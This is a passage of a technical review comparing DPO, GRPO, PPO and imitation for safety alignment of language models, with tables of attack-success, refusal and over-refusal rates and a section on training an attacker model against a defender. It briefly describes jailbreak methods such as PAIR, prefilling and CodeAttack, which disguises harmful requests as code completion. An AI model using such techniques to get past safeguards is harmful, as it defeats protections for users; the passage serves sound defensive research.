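Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often a newer copy of the policy replaced the one writing the training answers. All their runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and even the offline run used answers that this model had written. Because the answers came from much the same model throughout, the DPO runs differed mainly in the age of the answers. For mathematics, a program checked the final results. For instruction following, a reward model scored replies to 1,000 prompts from ChatGPT users.

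The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and a GPT-4 judge's scores on two instruction-following tests, all as percentages.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
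| Semi-online DPO, every 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

Semi-online DPO with a refresh every 100 updates closed the whole gap between offline and online DPO on Math500 and about 90% of it on NuminaMath. On instruction following, refreshing every five or ten updates closed at least 85% of the gap, though the result depends somewhat on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, refreshing every ten updates closed 93% of the gap on AlpacaEval but only 39% on Arena-Hard. Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable for instruction following, where 32 updates used up all the prompts.

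The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than refreshing the training answers. Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on these two mathematics tests. On instruction following, online DPO was ahead by five to eight points with the first judge, but GRPO was ahead on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. Slightly old answers may even help, since *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports more stable training with some off-policy answers than with only on-policy ones.

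These results come from a single starting model, and the reward model for instruction following favoured long answers. Training on fresh answers also didn't protect abilities that the judge didn't score. Online DPO on the user prompts alone cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that the answers need not be fresh. In their tests of instruction following, online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training with the same type of loss. They closed this gap without new answers by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, and by clipping the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token before it entered the loss. This worked only if the starting model already gave the offline answers a fairly high probability. A dataset's age may therefore matter less than how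 closely its answers resemble what the model would write itself.

### Models that learn little from themselves

A model's own answers are not always the best training data. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train three models on either their own answers or a fixed set from elsewhere, with the same preference model labelling both. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own answers, but only to 27.7% with the fixed set. Zephyr-7B, a weaker model, rose from 8.1% to 13.7% with its own answers and to 20.8% with the fixed set. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got slightly worse with its own answers.

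After a first round on the fixed set, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own answers, compared with only 3 from a second round on the fixed set. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied answers early in preference training and high-quality answers later. On this account, a model with little earlier training produces answers that are too similar for it to learn much from comparing them.

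The effect of the answers' source also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) changes only the data source in DPO and finds that a model's own answers help mostly on questions with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. But *CroCo* (2026) reports a clear difference on multilingual tasks. Training EuroLLM-9B on its own answers brought improvements in 10 of 14 settings, whereas with answers from a smaller model the gains were at most 1.7 points and often vanished. None of these experiments measured safety, and it is hard to say in advance whether refusing a harmful request is more like mathematics or open-ended writing.

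### Seven sources of safety data

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran this kind of test for safety. They gave six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the same initial training. They then ran offline DPO on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with seven different sources of preference pairs. They measured attack success on 100 prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

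| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Attack success, average of six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that people preferred in the dataset | The model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from a pool of six similar-sized models | Worst from the pool | 28% | 3–45% |
| Dataset answer, as labelled by people | Dataset answer, as labelled by people | 26% | 4–41% |
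| Best from a pool of all eleven models | Worst from the pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of its own | 14% | 1–29% |

Pairs that the model had written entirely by itself gave the lowest rate for all six models. A second set of 10,000 prompts, from Anthropic's harmlessness data, gave a similar result. When Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from general prompts, each model's average score on five standard tests of general ability varied by no more than two points across sources. A developer who looked only at those scores would not have seen the difference in safety.

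Wang and colleagues stress how badly the stronger models did as teachers, but answers that people had preferred did just as badly when the rejected answer was the model's own. Attack success was less than half as high when both answers came from the original dataset, which other models had written. The damage therefore seems to come more from pairing an outside answer with one of the model's own than from using outside answers at all.

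### Why the mixed pairs failed

Wang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a model can tell the two answers in a mixed pair apart by style. GPT-4o writes differently from a 7-billion-parameter model, so the policy can lower the DPO loss by favouring one style over the other, without learning anything about harm. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and the pairs had little effect after that. For example, once $\beta$ times the gap in $g$ reaches 5, the loss on a pair is 0.007 and the pair's weight in the update is about 1/75 of its initial value. The loss on the self-written pairs started high and fell slowly.

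To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected answers. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped in the self-written pairs. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was high where the answers were very easy to separate, lowest where they were moderately hard to separate, and higher again where the classifier could barely separate them. This last rise fits Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO on very similar answers can make a model less safe.

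This evidence is only a correlation, and more direct tests did not support any particular stylistic cue. Training on one set of mixed pairs gave an attack success rate of 51%. When Wang and colleagues matched the average length of chosen and rejected answers in that set, the rate was 49%. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs whose two answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. Either the policy was using some subtler cue, or the ease of separating chosen from rejected answers was not the main cause.

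The labels are another possible cause. In the mixed pairs, the outside answer was always the chosen one, even if the model's own answer was already a good refusal, and training on such a pair makes that refusal less likely. *AIR* (2025) gives this explanation some support. On general tasks, it scored every answer before forming pairs, so either the model's answer or the outside one could be chosen. Mixed pairs then did best, beating pairs with two outside answers by 1.4 points and pairs with two of the model's own answers by 2.6.

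The fairest comparison in *More is Less* is between the self-written pairs and the two pools, because a reward model picked the best and worst answers in all three. Self-written pairs have a smaller advantage in this comparison, with a rate of 14% against 22% and 28% for the pools. With 100 prompts, a rate near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the difference between self-written pairs and the larger pool could easily be chance for three of the six models, although it had the same sign for all six.

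The comparison also depends on how successful attacks are counted. When Wang and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, the larger pool did at least as well as self-written pairs on every model. That count is unreliable, because it gave a rate of 89% for one Mistral model trained on the smaller pool, while GPT-4o found only 3% of the answers fully harmful. A more serious gap is that none of the tests measured over-refusal, so the safest models may also have refused more harmless requests. The safety results also omit the models before DPO, so they do not show whether mixed pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

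All these runs were offline, since the model wrote its answers once, before DPO began. The experiment therefore produced its safest models without online training. Anyone who compared online RL with DPO on another model's answers would attribute to online RL a benefit that offline training on the model's own answers can also provide.

### Safety tests in 2026

Later studies of who writes the training answers have mostly used imitation instead of DPO. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) worked with reasoning models, which often comply with harmful requests even when they can recognise them as harmful. The researchers put an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, let the model write its reasoning and refusal, and discarded anything that a safety classifier rejected. They then trained the model to give the remaining answers without the instruction.

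Training on self-written answers gave the lowest average of harmful-answer and over-refusal rates for six of seven models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. For Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 19.6% to 4.5%, whereas SafeChain, a dataset written by a much larger model, raised it to 29.4%. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for which the outside dataset STAR-1 gave 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for self-written answers, but somewhat weakened reasoning. Lee and colleagues also had two models of similar size, one from each family, write safety data for each other. The DeepSeek model became safer with Qwen's answers, but the Qwen model lost 22.6 points in reasoning with DeepSeek's. Training on another model's answers can therefore harm reasoning even when that model is no stronger than the one being trained.

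Training on self-written data can still fail to make a model safer. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer prompts without the instruction to refuse, and kept only the prompts it answered safely five times out of five. Training on these did not help, and the average rose slightly to 21.3%, since the model already handled those prompts well. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a similar failure with DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. The model learned to rank the self-written refusal pairs perfectly but complied with harmful requests as before. Two attempts with other pairs also failed. The report attributes the failures to a small dataset and a strong initial tendency to comply, and cautions against trusting the training margin without testing what the model writes.

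Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, come closest to separating the effect of who wrote the training answers from the effect of when they were written. They trained five reasoning models on SafeChain prompts, using answers from an outside model, answers that each model had written once, as in *ThinkSafe*, or answers that each model wrote during training. Their safety score is 100 minus the average of three harmful-answer rates and two over-refusal rates. Averaged over the five models, it rose from 67.2 before training to 74.5 with outside answers, 85.7 with answers written once and 89.7 with answers written during training. The average reasoning score fell from 68.3 to 63.8, 64.8 and 67.9 respectively.

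By this measure, changing the author of the answers added about 11 points, and refreshing the answers added another 4. The loss also changed in the fresh runs, so the 4 points are not due to freshness alone. In those runs, the teacher was a frozen copy of the model with the safety instruction in its prompt. It read each new answer and gave its own probabilities for every next word fragment, which the student learned to match. This gives far more detailed feedback than imitating a finished answer. But *EOPSA* (2026) points out that if the student's answer begins badly, the teacher has to continue from that beginning, and its guidance breaks down later in the answer.

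Refreshing the answers also takes much longer. On the smallest Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues found that a similar method with fresh answers took 37.2 hours and reached an average rate of 28.9% for harmful answers and over-refusals. Training on answers the model had written once reached 29.7% in about three hours, including the time to write them. GRPO did worse, reaching 37.0% in 21.3 hours, although the model it trained reasoned slightly better. This is a single comparison on a model of 0.6 billion parameters, and GRPO also used a different loss and different feedback.

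Fresh answers helped less consistently against attackers who adapt. Fu and colleagues found that training on fresh answers made prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, less successful on all five models. Against PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites its prompt after each failure, training on fresh answers did better than training on answers written once for two of the models and worse for three. For Qwen3-8B, PAIR succeeded 12.8% of the time with fresh answers and 8.6% with answers written once. The fresh answers all responded to a fixed list of prompts, so the model had never trained against an attacker that changed its approach.

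## Safety experiments that compare DPO with online RL

Developers choose between whole training methods, each with its own loss, training answers and judge. Head-to-head tests show which method did better in a particular set-up, but seldom why. In most of these tests, online RL did slightly better than offline DPO on safety. In the most recent tests, however, giving the model good examples of safe answers often mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

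### PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues made an early comparison of DPO and PPO in 2024, using the SafeRLHF dataset. They first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate answers from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, then continued training it with either DPO or PPO. In each preference pair, the chosen answer was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They measured the results with two scoring models from SafeRLHF's creators that were not used in training. A helpfulness score of zero means the model was as helpful as the one SafeRLHF's creators had released.

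| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after imitating safe answers from SafeRLHF | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after imitating safe answers from SafeRLHF | 99.6% | 4.47 |

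Much of DPO's poor first result came from its data. Safety improved by 16 points when the starting model had already learned to write answers like those in the pairs, and by another 9 when the pairs with two unsafe answers were removed. Removing the pairs with two safe answers made the model safer still but much less helpful, presumably because those were the only pairs in which the chosen answer had been picked for its helpfulness.

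In iterative DPO, the latest model wrote new answers in each round and a learned reward model labelled them. After two rounds the safety rate was 99.7%, as good as PPO's, so new answers were enough to match it without changing the loss. The PPO models were still far more helpful, but some of that gap may come from needless refusals, which Xu and colleagues did not test for separately.

### Online RL for reasoning models

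Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond SFT* for using online RL on models that reason at length before answering. Developers usually make such models safer by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains them to imitate written examples of safe reasoning. The authors instead had the model write its own reasoning and answer to each prompt, scored the whole text with a general-purpose reward model, and updated the model with REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO without a value model. They took the prompts from STAR-1, a safety dataset, so that they could compare RL with SFT on STAR-1's answers to the same prompts.

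Their preference baseline was contrastive pivot optimisation (CPO), which contrasts safe with unsafe reasoning. They did not test plain DPO. The table gives scores on two safety benchmarks. AttaQ is a set of hostile questions, and a reward model rates the answers from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench measures the share of harmful requests the model refuses. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

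| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| + imitation (STAR-1) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| + CPO | 0.59 | 0.41 | 41.7 | 47.9 |
| + online RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| + imitation (STAR-1) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7 | 59.8 |
| + CPO | 0.79 | 0.55 | 68.3 | 53.5 |
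| + online RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2 | 58.3 |

Online RL had the best safety scores for both models, but its lead over CPO is hard to interpret because CPO used a different dataset, R2D-R1. That dataset also gave poor results when models were trained to imitate it. Training the DeepSeek model this way gave scores of 0.56 and 0.41 on the two safety tests, almost the same as CPO, so the data probably explain most of CPO's deficit on that model. On Qwen3-8B, CPO came within 0.03 of online RL on both tests despite using R2D-R1, but the resulting model was much worse at reasoning.

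Imitation of STAR-1 is a fairer baseline, and RL's gains over it are small on AttaQ and moderate on AIR-Bench. One clear advantage of RL is that it does not need written answers that suit the model. Imitating STAR-1's answers, which came from DeepSeek-R1, raised the AttaQ score by 0.39 for the DeepSeek model but by only 0.02 for Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture.

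Jia and colleagues also measured how each method affected the DeepSeek model's uncertainty about the next word at points in its reasoning where it may change course, such as "wait" and "alternatively". On hostile questions, average uncertainty fell from 0.24 bits to 0.12 after imitation and 0.09 after RL. On competition mathematics, it fell from 3.12 bits to 2.73 after imitation, but only to 3.00 after RL. The model trained with RL apparently explored less on hostile questions, where exploring was dangerous, but about as much as before on mathematics, where it was useful.

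The results of Jia and colleagues support online RL as a way to get more refusals without losing reasoning ability. Neither safety test contained harmless requests, however, so the results don't show how many of those refusals were needless. Jia and colleagues also didn't try attacks aimed at the particular model.

### Adding safe examples to GRPO

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* is less favourable to plain online RL. Chen and colleagues designed Beacon to make up for the missing training signal when every response in a group is unsafe, and to keep the model from refusing harmless requests as it becomes safer.

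Beacon's first part, safety signal recovery, changes what the model learns from. It sorts the eight answers to each prompt by advantage, pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, and keeps the three pairs with the widest gaps. For harmful prompts, it also raises the probability of a prewritten safe answer, including its reasoning. This gives the model a safe example even if all eight of its own answers were harmful. The safe answers come from ThinkSafe's self-written training data.

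The other part, safety-utility decoupled alignment, uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On a harmful prompt, the reward is the answer's safety score. On a harmless one, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. For example, a refusal that scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty gets a reward of 0.9 on a harmful prompt but only 0.6 on a harmless one. On harmless prompts only, an extra KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

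Chen and colleagues measured safety with the same score that Lee and colleagues used. It averages the rates of harmful answers on three collections of harmful prompts (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak) and the rate of refusals on harmless prompts from XSTest. A lower score is better, and refusals of harmless prompts count for only a quarter of it.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
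|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 6.3% |

Plain GRPO made Qwen3-4B slightly less safe overall. Harmful answers rose from 8.3% to 32.0% on StrongREJECT but became less common on the other two collections. GRPO made the other three models safer, and it beat ThinkSafe on both DeepSeek models. But it raised over-refusal on the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.4% to 25.6%, whereas Beacon left it at 0.4%.

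The paper also compared DPO directly with plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B. The average error was 17.9% for DPO and 15.5% for GRPO, a difference of 2.4 points. Both models refused 2.0% of the harmless prompts, and the DPO model reasoned slightly better, with an average score of 78.9 against 78.1. ThinkSafe, an offline method without RL, did 11 points better than GRPO. The paper gives no details of the DPO pairs. Wang and colleagues had found that attack success after DPO could vary fourfold with the source of the pairs, so better pairs might well have given DPO a lower error than GRPO.

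Safe examples alone do not explain Beacon's success. SFT followed by GRPO still had an error of 12.5%, and three GRPO variants designed to handle uniform groups did no better than plain GRPO. When Chen and colleagues removed the safe reference answers from Beacon but kept everything else, the error was 4.7%, still far below plain GRPO's. In their trial runs, plain GRPO received only a binary safety reward, whereas Beacon uses graded scores, so the finer reward may explain some of the difference.

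The tests of individual components also contain a mistake. One version of Beacon is reported to have an average error of 2.4% and an over-refusal rate of 14.4%, but over-refusal is one of the four rates in the average, so the average must be at least 3.6%. The main result looks more reliable, since human annotators and the automatic judge both measured Beacon's average error at 1.9%.

Beacon also resisted four automated attacks, including PAIR, on 300 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.6% against ThinkSafe and 11.8% against plain GRPO. The Beacon model had not trained against a learning attacker, unlike models trained with the DPO and GRPO versions of AdvGame.

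### The practical case for DPO

The strongest arguments for DPO are its low cost and that developers can read all the training data before training starts. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested what DPO can achieve on a small budget in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests and combined them with 18 styles of jailbreak. They trained only on prompts that the model had answered unsafely, using its answer as the rejected response and a safe answer from an unrelated model as the chosen one.

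The test prompts covered topics and jailbreak styles that were absent from training. With the full training sets of up to 6,410 pairs, attack success fell by 10–30% across four Llama and Qwen models. For three of them, most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs. A run cost as little as $3 for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and $20 for those with 70 or 72 billion. By comparison, Beacon's settings of 4,500 steps with 72 answers each require the model to write 324,000 answers, many with long reasoning.

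These were mixed pairs, in which an outside answer was always marked as better than the model's own. Such pairs had worked badly in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but here the model's answer really was unsafe every time. This is some evidence that wrong labels harmed the earlier results more than differences in style did.

Fast training may not lead to a quick release. In Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' project, 270 DPO runs took 45 hours in total, while the safety tests took 1,029 hours.

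Fixed pairs also let people correct mistakes before training. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, built a Hausa preference dataset by machine translation from English. Translation had softened some of the harmful language, so for 3,000 examples human editors restored the harmful meaning of the rejected answers and checked that the chosen answers were proper refusals. Editors cannot do this when a model learns from its answers within a minute of writing them, though developers can audit samples afterwards.

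Training can go wrong with either PPO or DPO, despite DPO's reputation for stability. In a programming test by Xu and colleagues, PPO with a small batch cut a model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, and they had to adjust three settings to raise it to 44.4%. On a harder set of programming problems, DPO on fixed pairs reduced the success rate from 15.2% to zero, and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

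A fixed dataset also doesn't guarantee repeatable results. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) report two DPO runs on a Llama model that were meant to differ in whether harmless or harmful pairs came first. One model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and the other 74.8%. The cause is unclear because the training software reshuffled the data and they did each run only once. When they repeated their best SFT runs with different random seeds, refusal rates usually varied by less than a percentage point.

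### Calibrating refusals with DPO

DPO can teach a model which requests to refuse if the training data includes pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. Zbib and colleagues tried this with 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful pairs, after SFT on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers. They tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts in Arabic.

DPO made three of the four models refuse less often and the fourth refuse more often, on both harmless and harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three, went from refusing 18.6% of harmless prompts to 13.7%, and from 92.4% of harmful ones to 89.5%. Llama-3-8B's refusals rose from 22.0% to 31.3% on harmless prompts and from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful ones. No model improved on both measures, so DPO mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. A response to a harmful prompt that isn't a refusal may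 still be harmless or confused, so these rates do not directly measure harmful compliance.

In the Hausa study, DPO reduced refusals of harmless prompts but worsened the Hausa in refusals of harmful ones. SFT on the human-corrected examples made Qwen2.5-7B refuse 40.5% of harmless prompts, and adding 7,000 uncorrected translations lowered this to 24.5%. DPO then lowered the rate to 11.0% for both models, and both still refused every harmful prompt. But the quality of the Hausa in those refusals, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.02 for the first model and from 0.35 to 0.04 for the second.

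Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse and DPO taught it when. Their figures are also consistent with DPO simply undoing the SFT. Before any training, the model already refused every harmful prompt and only 9.6% of harmless ones, with a quality score of 0.02, mostly because it could hardly write Hausa. DPO returned the model almost exactly to where it had started on all these measures.

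More training data can also make a model refuse too many harmless prompts. In experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20% of harmless prompts after training on about 4,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B, after 50,000 pairs, refused up to 35% of a general set of harmless prompts and 70% of an especially difficult set. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate hardly changed even with 100,000 pairs. Developers therefore have to find the right amount of data for each model.

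### A perfect margin and no refusals

In the Brazilian-Portuguese project behind *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the DPO run on self-written pairs failed. Training ended with an average margin of 1.03 between the model's refusals and its harmful answers, but the resulting first-generation model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts.

The margin compares two complete texts, but the model's behaviour depends largely on whether its first few words begin a refusal. DPO's implied reward, $\beta g$, averaged 0.85 for the refusals. Since $\beta$ was 0.1, $g$ averaged 8.5, and a typical refusal became $e^{8.5}$, or about 5,000, times as likely. But a particular refusal of several dozen words may start with a probability of one in a trillion, and 5,000 times that is still negligible. The rejected answers were still about a sixth as likely as before, and the model could also comply in different words.

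After DPO had failed, the developers successfully trained the second-generation model by imitation, using 1,539 examples of refusals mixed with helpful answers and general data. The refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from at most 3% to 97.2% (of 218 prompts), and the over-refusal rate was 9.2%. DPO, like GRPO, seems to need a model that already refuses fairly often, as the Llama and Qwen models did.

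### What the model forgets

A model can lose other abilities during safety training. The best evidence that online RL limits such losses comes from tasks unrelated to safety. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either GRPO or SFT to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. GRPO left scores on six tests of other abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

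The KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models, and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. Online RL stays close to the original model because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. In further tests, Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy methods stayed closer to the original model than offline ones, whether or not training included bad answers to avoid. DPO's training does include bad answers, but that alone is unlikely to protect a model from forgetting.

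Online sampling isn't strictly necessary to limit forgetting, however. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL also did as well as RL.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) included two safety tests when measuring what models forget while learning something else. On models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, GRPO again caused less forgetting than SFT. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the protection came mainly from on-policy answers. Answers that the model had written once, before training, did not protect it enough. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially and took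 much less compute than fully online training.

Results from safety training are less consistent. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on GRPO, the average reasoning score of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 67.7 to 63.3 after plain GRPO, while that of Qwen3-8B rose from 76.1 to 78.9 after DPO. Staying close to the original model may also be a disadvantage in safety training, because a model that nearly always complies with some jailbreak has to change a great deal, and a method that favours small changes may leave that behaviour unchanged.

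The table compares the main methods. The costs come from different models and hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | What it needs | Reported cost | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | A few thousand pairs in which the rejected answer is clearly worse | $3 for a small model, $20 for a large one (Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues) | Over-refusal as data grow; good training metrics with no change in behaviour |
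| Iterative DPO | A judge, and new answers in each round | Two rounds to match PPO's safety (Xu and colleagues) | Less helpful answers than PPO's |
| Plain GRPO | A judge, and a model that sometimes answers safely | 21.3 hours for a 0.6-billion-parameter model (Lee and colleagues) | Nothing to learn from uniformly unsafe groups; over-refusal of up to 25.6% |
| GRPO with safe reference answers (Beacon) | A judge, written safe answers, and prompts sorted into harmful and harmless | 4,500 steps on four A100 processors for models of up to 8 billion parameters (Chen and colleagues) | Errors in the judge's scores or in the sorting of prompts |
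| Imitation of self-written safe answers (ThinkSafe) | A model that can refuse when told to, and a safety classifier | About three hours for a 0.6-billion-parameter model (Lee and colleagues) | Weaker results on DeepSeek models; answers that grow stale during training |

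## Experiments that train an attacker alongside the model

Almost all the training runs compared so far used a fixed list of prompts, even when the model wrote fresh answers to them. Real attackers change their prompts, so several research groups have trained an attacker that rewrites prompts to break the current model while the model learns to resist. Models trained this way are harder to break, but a good part of the improvement comes from the judge and from how the model samples its answers. Protection against other kinds of attack is uneven.

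### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

A model can resist every attack known at its release and still fail against a later one. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a GPT-4 version that OpenAI released in November 2023. It was robust by the standards of the time, but in March 2024 researchers jailbroke it with CodeAttack, which presents a harmful request as a code-completion task.

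A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful during training. Once the model almost always refuses an attack, few of GRPO's groups contain both refusals and harmful answers, so the model learns little from it. An attacker rewarded for breaking the current model is trained to find prompts that still work.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with RL on fixed prompts soon gave almost no harmful answers to them, but did worse on new jailbreaks than a model trained against a learning attacker. An attacker trained against a frozen model has little incentive to change a tactic that still works, and it came to rely mostly on one. When GPT-4o sorted about 250 of its attacks by main tactic, 86% embedded the request in a detailed context. When the defender learned too, no tactic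 accounted for more than 30% of the attacks.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, a method by Liu and colleagues, uses one model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. Each round begins with one of 26,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful and harmless requests. Half of the seeds are harmful. The attacker rewrites half of the harmful seeds and half of the harmless ones, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. The attacker has to disguise a harmful seed while keeping its aim, and make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless.

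The defender receives only the resulting prompt and writes an answer. In both roles, the model first reasons in a passage hidden from its opponent. A judge model, WildGuard, then assesses whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

The defender's main reward has two parts. The first is positive for a harmless answer and negative for a harmful one. The second is positive when the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and negative otherwise. The attacker's main reward is the negative of the sum of these two parts. Both roles also get a smaller reward for following the required format, and the attacker gets another for preserving the seed's intent.

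The harmless seeds are meant to deter blanket refusal. Suppose each part of the main reward is worth one point. A defender that refuses everything earns 2 points on a harmful prompt, but on a harmless one it gains a point for the harmless answer and loses a point for refusing. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it averages 1 point, while a defender that can tell them apart averages 2. If all the seeds were harmful, both defenders would score the same.

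Finally, the algorithm updates the shared model with REINFORCE++, the PPO-like method that Jia and colleagues also used. It standardises the advantages separately for each role, because one set of weights has to learn from opposite rewards. The next round starts with the updated attacker and defender. To preserve the model's conversational ability, Liu and colleagues optionally also train it to imitate 30,000 answers that the starting model wrote to harmless prompts.

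### The equilibrium theorem

Self-RedTeam comes with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. Let $\pi_A$ be the attacker's policy, which produces a prompt $x$, and $\pi_D$ the defender's policy, which produces an answer $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is $-1$ for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. A plain refusal counts as safe but of low quality, and earns 0. The players solve

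$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker's and defender's policies are at an equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt has a reward of at least 0, which means the answer is safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $x_0$. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would bring the average reward down to $-1$. The equilibrium attacker must make the average reward at least as low, so the average reward at equilibrium is also $-1$. But the defender could raise it to at least 0 by changing only its own policy, to one that refuses everything. This contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

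This is a much stronger statement than the coverage theorems allow, because it applies to prompts that the attacker never sent in training. But real training does not secure the guarantee. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, so an attack that fools both the judge and the defender does not count as a failure. The theorem also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and present the theorem as describing the endpoint.

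The actual rewards also differ from those in the theorem. The terms for format and preserved intent are not strictly opposed, so Liu and colleagues reinterpret them as penalties for breaking rules about what each player may do. The theorem then holds only against attackers that follow the rules, and only approximately unless the penalties are very large. Training also includes a KL penalty, which makes the attacker unlikely to try strange strings of characters.

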